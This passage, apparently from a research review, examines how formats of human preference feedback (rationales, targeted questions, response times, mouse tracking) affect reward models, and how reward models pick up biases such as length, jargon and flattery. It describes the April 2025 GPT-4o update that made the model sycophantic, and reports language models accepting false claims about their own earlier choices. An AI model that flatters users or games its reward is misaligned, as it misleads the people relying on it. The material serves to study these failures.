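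The content of the rationales still mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales between examples, the model trained on them won less than 1 percent of comparisons against the model trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning, it won 10 percent. Careless explanations could therefore do considerable harm, though neither test included a model trained without rationales.

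The paper's theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. Its upper bound on the error is lowest when the verdict almost determines the rationale. A rationale that only repeats "the first answer is better" meets this condition perfectly but contains no information about the criteria.

### Rationales as directions in an embedding space

A rationale can help most when the real reason for a choice always occurs with an irrelevant feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a reward model can predict all the choices from colour alone. A model that does this will choose wrongly when the larger box is blue.

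Their method represents each attempt as a list of numbers φ. A language model that stays fixed during training converts the task description into a list θ and the rationale into a list ψ. The reward is φ · θ, and the method splits it into two parts:

reward explained by the reason = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / |ψ|²,

remaining reward = φ · θ − reward explained by the reason.

The first part depends only on how far φ extends in the direction of the rationale. Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the annotator prefers attempt A to attempt B.

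| | φ | Explained by the reason | Remaining | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | (3, 1) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Attempt B | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Difference | | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the explained difference, 1.6, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. The strict version of the method also penalizes the square of the remaining difference, 0.36, which pushes the rest of the two responses' rewards towards equality. A looser version only encourages the explained difference to exceed the remaining one. Another term limits the explained part's share of the reward, so that the model can't assign the whole reward to it.

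In a single task, these losses don't guarantee that the model will learn size. If the larger cube is always red, the model can satisfy them all by representing redness in the direction for "the cube is larger". The useful information comes from using the same rationale in several tasks. Hwang and colleagues made the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others, so a simple preference for one colour no longer fits every choice.

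They then swapped the colours and tested the reward models again. With two tasks, the strict version was right in 88 percent of comparisons on average, against 71 percent for a model trained on the same tasks without rationales. With four tasks, the advantage almost disappeared (88 against 86 percent), probably because the more varied data already made colour a poor predictor. When the models worked from images, however, the four-task averages were 98.5 percent for the strict version and 70.5 percent for the model trained without rationales.

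Annotators don't need to give a rationale for every comparison. On the task of picking up the larger cube, accuracy after the colour swap was 82 percent with all the rationales and 78 percent with a quarter of them.

All the feedback in these experiments was synthetic, and in the colour experiments the stated reason was always the only relevant difference. People often have several reasons but state only one. If answer A is both safer and more truthful than B, and the annotator writes only "safer", the strict version pushes the rest of the reward difference towards zero, including the part due to truthfulness. This is another form of assume-negative training. The looser version is less affected because it allows other differences.

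Other methods try to separate causes from surface features without asking annotators. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a system that gets its criteria from a language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's internal representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors, such as length, that shouldn't. Both methods save annotators' time, but neither records why a particular annotator made a choice.

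### Questions about what the learner doesn't know

Answering questions about one criterion at a time takes less effort than writing an explanation. In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan added questions about individual features, called feature queries, to ordinary comparisons. In 2024, Peng, Sun and colleagues proposed pragmatic feature preferences, in which people say which features matter and then compare two options on each one. Hwang and colleagues object that both methods need task-specific features defined in advance.

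Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also start from a list of features but choose the questions according to what the robot still has to learn. Suppose someone has shown a robot how to carry coffee while keeping it away from a laptop, but paid little attention to the robot's distance from people. The system first sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of relevance. It then sets its initial beliefs about their weights as follows:

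- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that seem irrelevant, it assumes weights close to zero.

The system then selects the pairs of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. These tend to differ in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. The model of the answer is

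log-odds = sum of βₖ × wₖ × dₖ,

where dₖ is the difference on feature k, wₖ is its weight, and βₖ is the attention it receives. After a request to focus on distance from people, the system sets β to zero for everything else.

Merker and colleagues tested the new initial beliefs and the request to focus with 12 participants. Each participant tried both components together, each one alone, and neither. For each combination, participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The researchers measured how well the learned reward selected good movements.

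Both components helped significantly, and each worked better with the other. The effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were 0.92 for the initial beliefs, 0.87 for the request and 0.58 for their interaction. Partial eta squared is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the associated error, so its maximum is 1.

These are very large effects, but the experiment favoured the method. The researchers gave the system the correct grouping of features, which it would normally have to work out. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study measured how well people could communicate a given goal, not whether the questions recover a person's own priorities.

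Participants found questions easier to answer and less demanding when they were asked to focus on a particular feature. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another liked balancing the features personally.

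Feedback that records only one reason does lose information. Someone who considers only the distance from people can show that more distance is better, but not how much extra distance justifies a longer route past the laptop. In simulations, adding the request without the new initial beliefs eventually led to worse results than the standard method. The method limits the combined size of the weights to 1, so increasing one weight lowers the limit on the others. If the weight for distance from people rises to 0.9, the combined size of the other weights can be at most √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, even if the person cares about the laptop just as much.

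Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but leave this for future work. A developer could also mix focused questions with overall comparisons, which do show how people balance the features.

### Response times

Some signals require no extra answers from annotators. If people decide faster when their preference is strong, response times give some information about its strength. *ResponseRank* uses them this way, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments not designed to study response times often have the necessary time stamps.

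The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold of b for answer A or −b for answer B. The rate v represents how strongly the annotator prefers A. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that a version of this model reduces to Bradley–Terry when we ignore response times.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to find the average preference of people who disagree. The following example has two groups of annotators and b = 1.

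| | Share of annotators | Preference for A, v | Choose A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 75% | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Strongly prefer B | 25% | −3 | 0.2% | 0.33 |

Answer A gets 55 percent of the votes, but the average preference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.375, which favours B. The votes alone don't show this because a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

The proposed estimator gives quick decisions more weight. With b = 1, the weight is about 4.0 for a decision after 0.2 time units, 1.0 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after a full unit. The weight is positive if the annotator chose A and negative if they chose B. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of this signed weight equals the average preference for any mix of annotators, even if each makes only one choice. They also show how to estimate b from response times if it is unknown.

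The estimator recovers the average strength of annotators' preferences but not their criteria, because a quick rejection looks the same whether the annotator found the response harmful or false.

The main version of the estimator also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, a cautious annotator with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference. With long answers, most of the recorded time may also be reading time. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems, but its real-world test used choices that take little reading, between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones.

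Faults that annotators overlook are harder to deal with. Xing suggests that response times could help identify rewards when attention is limited. But an annotator who misses a false claim in a fluent answer may choose that answer quickly, and under the drift-diffusion model the mistake would count as a strong preference.

### Gaze and mouse movements

Data on what annotators read could help find such mistakes. If an annotator never looked at the sentence with the wrong drug dose, their choice can't reflect that error.

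Eye tracking needs special equipment, so de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements instead in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and response pairs, and annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each of the 300 participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or 30 cents per judgment.

Annotators reread part of the text in 54 percent of cases, most often in the response they went on to choose. They tended to skip the later parts of responses, so errors near the end of a long answer may have less influence on the labels. Annotators agreed more often when they reread a response and less often when they took a long time. The lower agreement on slow decisions fits the idea that these decisions reflect weak preferences, although difficult texts could also explain it.

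Reading data show what an annotator could have noticed but not what they thought of it. Someone may spend a long time on a sentence because it is false or because it is badly written.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, found that eye-tracking features made reward models more accurate. The features came from models that generate eye-tracking data, so they can indicate which words readers usually look at, but not which ones the annotator of a particular pair overlooked.

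### Comparing the formats

Few studies directly compare feedback formats. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six formats in ten environments, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions of which kinds of situation are good or bad. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best. But the simulated descriptions contained the average true reward for a group of similar situations. Human annotators could not normally supply that figure, so the ranking may differ with real people.

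The table compares the formats in this section with judgments on a fixed list.

| Format | What it recovers | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment on every listed criterion | Each listed criterion | The list is complete, and the judgments don't influence each other | One answer per criterion |
| Preference on criteria the annotator names | The criteria that annotators think of | Different wordings can be matched, and people name what matters | Little more than half the time of an overall preference per label, but several labels per pair |
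| Preference under a written criterion | How that criterion applies to the pair | Annotators understand the criterion in the same way | Writing and checking; over a third of examples lost in one benchmark |
| Written rationale | The stated reason | The reason is true and covers most of the difference | Writing time, though a fraction of the comparisons may be enough |
| Targeted question | The weight of a feature the learner is unsure of | The system knows the relevant features and which ones it has yet to learn | A few answers, plus overall comparisons to recover the trade-offs |
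| Response time | The average strength of preference | Quick decisions reflect strong preferences, and annotators are equally cautious | Almost nothing beyond recording the time |
| Gaze or mouse movements | Which parts of the text the annotator read | Looking at a passage means processing it | Eye-tracking equipment, or blurred text that changes how people read |

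## How much trained reward models lose in practice

Every extra question takes annotators time, so developers need to know how much worse a reward model is without it. Few studies measure this directly. Most show instead that the scores give some criterion too little weight or a superficial feature too much. Either can happen because annotators overlook a fault, because their records leave out a fault they noticed, or because the model learns badly from good records. Asking annotators for more reasons helps only if the records leave out something they noticed.

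### Factual errors in overall scores

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected two kinds of judgment on the same 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten possible errors, answering yes or no for each. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each error took off the overall score.

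Refusing a reasonable request cost the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text cost much less, and four errors, including harmfulness, got a weight of zero. The zeros don't mean that people ignored harm. Each of those four errors occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the texts, and the regression was a lasso, which shrinks all weights to avoid fitting noise. In the usual formulation, the weight of an error with frequency p, unrelated to the others, shrinks by

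α / (p × (1 − p)).

With the paper's α of 0.01 and a frequency of 1 percent, the regression would estimate any effect smaller than about one point on the five-point scale as zero.

The low weight for factual errors is harder to dismiss, but it could mean either that people cared little about such errors or that they didn't notice them. The checklist answers were also least reliable for factuality. Agreement between annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes in the checklist answers push the estimated weight towards zero, even if people care a great deal about factual accuracy.

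Another experiment in the paper suggests that people often miss factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' checklists with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer.

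These crowdworkers were answering a direct question about factual errors, so a longer form would not have helped them. They also rated a text as less factual when the researchers showed it with the wrong prompt, although their instructions were to judge its truth independently of the prompt. Even a complete checklist can therefore record only the faults that annotators notice, mixed with some of their general impression of the text.

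The study's language models are now obsolete, but its findings about annotators may well still apply. Overall scores had a 0.68 correlation with assertiveness, so a reward model trained on them could easily learn to reward a confident tone.

### Probing six criteria

Trained reward models can lose information that their data contain. *Probing Preference Representations* tests for this with MRMBench, a benchmark published in November 2025. The researchers freeze a reward model, which represents a prompt and a response as a list of numbers, h. They then train a simple classifier that uses h to predict human ratings on one criterion.

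A successful classifier shows that h contains information about the criterion, but the reward may still give that information no weight. A failed classifier is stronger evidence, because the reward is itself a weighted sum of h. If no weighted sum can predict correctness, the reward can't track it well either.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for two of the models. One version of the test has two classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the other adds a class in between.

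| Criterion | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, two classes | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, three classes | RM-Gemma-2B, two classes | RM-Gemma-2B, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 87.3 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 21.5 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 38.2 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 63.0 | 82.2 | 62.1 |
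| Average | 79.6 | 67.0 | 74.4 | 44.4 |

No model did well on every criterion. GPM-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest averages, and its 51.5 percent on three-class correctness was the best of the 16 models in the main comparison. RM-Gemma-2B was hardly better than chance at recognizing harm.

Some of these figures probably reflect the classifier more than the reward model. Five models scored exactly 90.9 percent on two-class complexity, as they would if the classifier always gave the most common rating. RM-Gemma-2B's 21.5 percent on three-class coherence is worse than random guessing, which would get 33 percent.

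The gap between harm and correctness is more consistent. In the three-class test, every model with an average above 60 percent scored at least 26 points higher on harm than on correctness. This fits the idea that preference data contain too little information about truth. The gap could also arise because harm is often visible in the text, while checking a fact requires knowledge, or because the ratings for the two criteria came from different datasets.

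The researchers also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. The reward models' MRMBench scores had correlations above 0.8 with the language models' results on every criterion. But the ten reward models differed in size and in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data could have improved both the scores and the results.

### Flattery, jargon and other superficial features

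A reward model that misses what people care about may rely on features that merely accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewriting changes a text's style.

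For each feature, such as jargon, vagueness or lists, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. Four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preferences, disagreed with the majority on 39.4 percent of pairs on average. The rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness but only about 13 percent for lists. Averaged over the features, people slightly preferred responses with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model gave higher scores to responses with more of it (+0.36).

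The 39.4 percent is somewhat hard to interpret because it includes the noise in a vote of three people. The measure also counts a pair that participants called a tie as a preference for the plainer response, even though a reward model nearly always scores one response higher than the other.

The training data partly explain the pattern. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time, a much weaker preference than the models showed. Perhaps people chose some answers for their expertise, and those answers also contained jargon. Overall choices would not distinguish a preference for expertise from a preference for jargon. Recorded reasons might, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

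A reward model can also choose the wrong response because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reduce this problem by starting with pairs that a model already ranks correctly. For most features, they remove the feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. Another AI model then checks that the better response is still better. Seven reward models reversed between 11.4 and 26.6 percent of their correct judgments. Two of them reversed 11.4 and 23.3 percent, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal because they had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, about 83 percent.

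However, the reversal rate overstates the net damage. The model with 83 percent accuracy and the lower reversal rate turned 288 correct judgments into wrong ones, but it also turned 243 wrong ones into correct ones, so its accuracy over all 3,004 pairs fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Small changes in wording, rather than the feature itself, may have caused many of the reversals.

One test added a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better response, and one reward model then reversed 55 percent of its correct judgments. This could reflect racial bias or a reasonable penalty for an AI system making irrelevant claims about its identity. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it adds the statement to only one of the responses.

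### Longer answers in MultiPref

The preference for longer responses shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference is a bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 identified annotators. When one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73 percent of the votes. Longer responses may win because their length impresses people or because they contain more useful information.

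The paper models the choices of annotator k as

log-odds = reward difference + θₖ × d,

where θₖ is that annotator's bias towards longer answers. The value of d is 1 if the first response is much longer, −1 if the second is, and 0 otherwise. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, if the annotators' assignments overlap enough, the votes identify the differences between their biases but not the average bias. Someone could add 0.5 to every θₖ and subtract 0.5 from the reward of every long answer without changing any predicted vote. Xing's example of a shared taste for concise answers has the same ambiguity.

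Mistakes about the average matter because training amplifies them. If the KL penalty has strength β, an undeserved reward advantage of c multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(c/β) once training has converged. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

In one experiment, simulated annotators choosing between two otherwise identical answers picked the one signed with a woman's name about 72 percent of the time. Training with DPO raised the language model's probability of using a woman's name from 50 percent to 96 percent.

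Training a small model with DPO on the real votes from MultiPref lengthened its answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). It is hard to predict, though, how much a preference in the labels will change a model's answers. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting almost exactly as strongly as length, but DPO raised its frequency only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between training runs.

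### What the corrections must know

Bharadwaj et al. and Ferrara et al. each propose a correction, and *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits a finished reward model. All three approaches require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance.

| Correction | What it changes | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training | The training pairs | The feature, a way to detect it, and instructions for exaggerating it |
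| Bias-adjusted DPO | The model of the annotators' choices | The feature, a way to detect it, and the level at which a shared preference counts as bias |
| BiasReducer | The weights that turn h into a reward | A list of features, rewrites that vary each one, and a set of preference pairs |

For counterfactual training, Bharadwaj and colleagues start with pairs in which neither response has a given feature, such as jargon. They have a language model add the feature to the rejected response, then train the reward model to keep preferring the other one. After training, the reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. In the new pairs, the feature is always in the rejected response, so the model may learn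 that lists are bad rather than irrelevant.

**Bias-adjusted DPO** learns the bias terms θₖ together with the language model and leaves them out of the final model. Since the votes don't determine the average bias, the developer has to choose a reference point. By default, the target is to keep the feature as common as it was in the starting model. In the simulation, the probability of a woman's name ended at 54 or 55 percent instead of 96. On MultiPref, the method removed about half of the added length.

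The method removes only the bias that the developer declares, and other biases can get worse. When an older method that penalizes length was used at its published strength, the small model's answers fell to 138 tokens, but the frequency of Markdown rose to 70 percent, higher than with ordinary DPO.

**BiasReducer.** For each feature on the list, this method finds the direction C in which h tends to change when the feature does. It then reduces the reward's dependence on that direction:

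new weights = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

The setting λ controls how strong the edit is. Suppose h contains only a number for length and a number for accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and that longer responses tend to be more accurate, so C = (1, 0.5). With λ = 1, the new weights are −0.2 for length and 0.4 for accuracy. The reward no longer varies with length on average, but accuracy counts for less than half as much as before.

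Liu and colleagues limit such damage by choosing a λ that reduces accuracy only slightly on held-out preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators favoured lists in the collection these pairs come from, so the pairs may contain some of the same biases. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects edits without preference labels, based on how strongly the rewards vary with each feature and how much each edit would change the rewards.

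Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on a benchmark of misleading style and from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. On a set of real votes in which style conflicted with the preferred answer, average accuracy rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, a large gain that still left the models only about as accurate as random guessing. The edits remove much of a misleading signal but don't add a signal for whatever led people to prefer the other answer.

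The researchers also trained language models with one of the edited reward models. With the original rewards, one small model's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, but an AI judge's quality score barely changed (from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). With the edited rewards, its answers averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. For a second model, the edit shortened the answers but did not change their quality.

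### Videos with several harms

Safety classifiers show missing reasons more directly because they output a list of harms. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label videos with any of six harms, such as violence, abuse and illegal activity. About a quarter of the harmful videos in its main test set have more than one harm.

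Their baseline learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

correct labels / (correct labels + α × false alarms + β × missed labels),

with both α and β fixed at 1. If a video has two harms and the model names only one, it earns 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The new method adjusts α and β during training to steer the ratio of missed labels to false alarms towards a target.

The table covers the 166 videos with at least two harms. Overlap is the number of labels in both the predicted and true lists, divided by the number in either. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true labels found, and the table gives its average over the six harms. The number of flagged videos can be calculated from the scores in the paper.

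| Model | Videos flagged as unsafe | Overlap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-8B, an earlier specialized model | 144 | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Starting point for both methods below | 102 | 28.7% | 31.9% |
| Baseline with fixed penalties | 164 | 63.1% | 52.2% |
| Adjusted penalties | 165 | 66.1% | 66.4% |

The baseline recognized nearly every video as unsafe, but its lists of harms were far from complete or accurate. If every video had exactly two harms, a model that always named one of them and nothing else would have an overlap of 50 percent. A developer who tested only the verdicts would see almost no difference between the last two models.

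In one example video, a robber points a gun at a shop employee while others try to break a glass display case. The baseline focuses on the theft and flags only illegal activity, while the new method also flags violence. Yang and colleagues say the baseline tends to focus on a single salient aspect, but they illustrate this with only three videos. In the other two, the baseline misjudges the scene rather than leaving out a second harm.

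The baseline trained on full lists of harms, so one-reason records can't explain its failures. A model can therefore focus too much on the most obvious fault even when its labels include the others. The prompt may have contributed, since it limits the answer to "the most relevant categories", but both methods used it. These results suggest that complete labels alone are not enough, but they don't measure how much worse the baseline would have been with one label per video.

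### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

In the best-known case from a deployed product, the feedback recorded verdicts without reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May 2025.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

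A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the answer's accuracy or its flattery. When thumbs feedback is combined with another signal, a small change in their weights can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the score by 0.2.

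The episode shows that this kind of failure can reach a widely used product, but not how much the missing reasons contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used memory and fresher data, and thought the changes may have caused the problem together even though each had looked beneficial alone. Results from its standard evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Asking users for reasons might not have helped, since people who enjoy flattery may sincerely call a flattering answer helpful.

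### Isolating the label format

None of these studies trained two reward models on the same outputs while changing only the label format. Hosking and colleagues came closest, because their two groups judged the same texts in different formats, but they didn't train a reward model on either set of judgments. The robot study that compared freeform and overall preferences trained on both, but it also changed how the robot's policy used the rewards. The bias calculated for a harm-first log shows how large the loss could be but doesn't measure the loss in real data.

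Cole and colleagues isolated the effect of the format for photographs by deleting all but one label per image. A similar experiment with reward models looks feasible because PKU-SafeRLHF already lists every harm category that applies to a response. A researcher could train one model on the full lists and another on the same responses with only the top-ranked category left, then remove one harm from responses that contain several and compare how the two models score the results. To include falsehood, the researcher would first need truthfulness labels for those responses, preferably from experts, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many factual errors even when asked about them.

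## Whether the reasons people give are the reasons they used

An annotator's reason may describe the response or the annotator's own judgment. A fact-checker can test the claim "This response is false," but nobody besides the annotator can observe the judgment described in "I rejected this response because it is false." Someone might reject a false response for its rude tone and then cite the falsehood, which is a real flaw in the response but not why they rejected it.

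Developers who train a separate model for each criterion mainly need the first kind of statement to be true, while those who want to know how much each criterion counted in people's decisions need the second.

### Reports of one's own reasons

People can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

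People also cite causes that had no effect. In another experiment, students read a scene from a novel, and some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost the same effect.

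Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer their reasons from what seems plausible instead of observing them. Such reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects a response for insulting the user will probably say so, but one who is swayed by the order of the answers probably won't.

If annotators work out their reasons this way, the reasons may add little to what an outsider could guess from the response and the verdict. A developer could ask other people to guess the reasons and compare the answers, but a close match would be hard to interpret. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique of Nisbett and Wilson, argues that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test. The two groups may agree because both are guessing, or because the true reason is obvious. If annotators' own reasons predicted their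 later choices better than the outsiders' guesses did, that would be evidence that the reasons contain information the guesses lack.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments resembles rating a response on several criteria. Students watched an interview in which a teacher behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version believed the features had lowered their opinion of the teacher, when in fact their opinion of the teacher had lowered their ratings of the features. Ratings of AI responses on different criteria may correlate for the same reason. An annotator may dislike a response first, then judge it untruthful, and sincerely give untruthfulness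 as the reason for the dislike.

### When such reports can be accurate

These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were often mistaken. They acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to name a more important cause than the one under study. In one case, a badly focused projector had no effect on participants' ratings of a film, and most of them correctly said so.

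The stockings are also an extreme case because they were identical, which left no difference in quality to report. Two AI responses usually differ in substance, so an annotator has real reasons available.

The 1981 critique calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that cues about what the researchers expected could explain their data. In a 1984 passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as a "rich source of data". They wanted researchers to combine such reports with other data. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after people responded, and they accept that interrupting people during a judgment, or training them to observe it, might give better results.

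### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone switches their choice. In the original version, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked for an explanation. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half.

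Wu repeated the experiment with 50 online participants, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu then showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out the swap in 9 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

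People probably notice swaps more often than the experiment indicates. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, but 40 percent of participants showed some form of awareness. Some wrote justifications that fitted their original choice better than the response swapped in for it. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

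The website recorded each choice before the swap, so the experiment shows a problem with the justifications, not the choices. Wu treats the result as a threat to preference labels, but it is most relevant to datasets in which people explain their verdicts after giving them.

AI annotators don't reliably avoid the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5 percent of the time when its reasoning was included, but 52 percent of the time when the earlier message contained only its choice.

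### Ratings, rankings and the most prominent attribute

People's reasons can also depend on the question they are asked. In 1988, the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic argued that the most prominent attribute counts for more when people choose between two options than when they adjust one option to make it as good as the other. An annotator who considers safety most important might choose between two responses on safety alone, but weigh it against usefulness when scoring them. "Safety" would then accurately explain the annotator's choice, but it would be a poor guide to the scores.

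Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately choose the better response in each pair or call the two equal. The ratings and pairwise judgments disagreed in about 60 percent of 500 comparisons.

Most of these disagreements involved ties. In 45 percent of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14 percent of all comparisons, which is about a third of those where both produced a winner.

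Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scoring agreement between the two formats the same way gives 40.6 + 45 / 2 = 63.1 percent. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the format mattered no more than changing the annotator.

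The paper provides mixed evidence on whether people used different criteria when rating responses than when comparing them. According to the abstract, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. In a later example, however, the annotators preferred the denser response in the comparison and penalized its density in the ratings.

### Comments from image-safety annotators

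Even a sincere annotator will record the wrong reason if their real one doesn't fit the available categories. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied this with 637 annotators and 1,000 AI-generated images, most of which came from prompts designed to produce unsafe results. Annotators rated how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, then selected reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotypes. They could also add a comment.

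The 5,372 comments contain many reasons outside the three main harm categories:

- **Emotional reactions.** Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, and some of these concerned images that the annotator had marked as not harmful.
- **Moral judgments.** Annotators objected to unfair treatment of a group, for example, or expressed concern for people whom an image might traumatize.
- **Context and quality.** Some annotators found distorted faces disturbing, and others were troubled by red paint because viewers might mistake it for blood.

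Wang and colleagues also observed that nudity seemed to outweigh violence or stereotypes in some annotators' judgments. They suggest asking annotators for a primary and a secondary concern, which would record a reason that a more noticeable one might otherwise hide.

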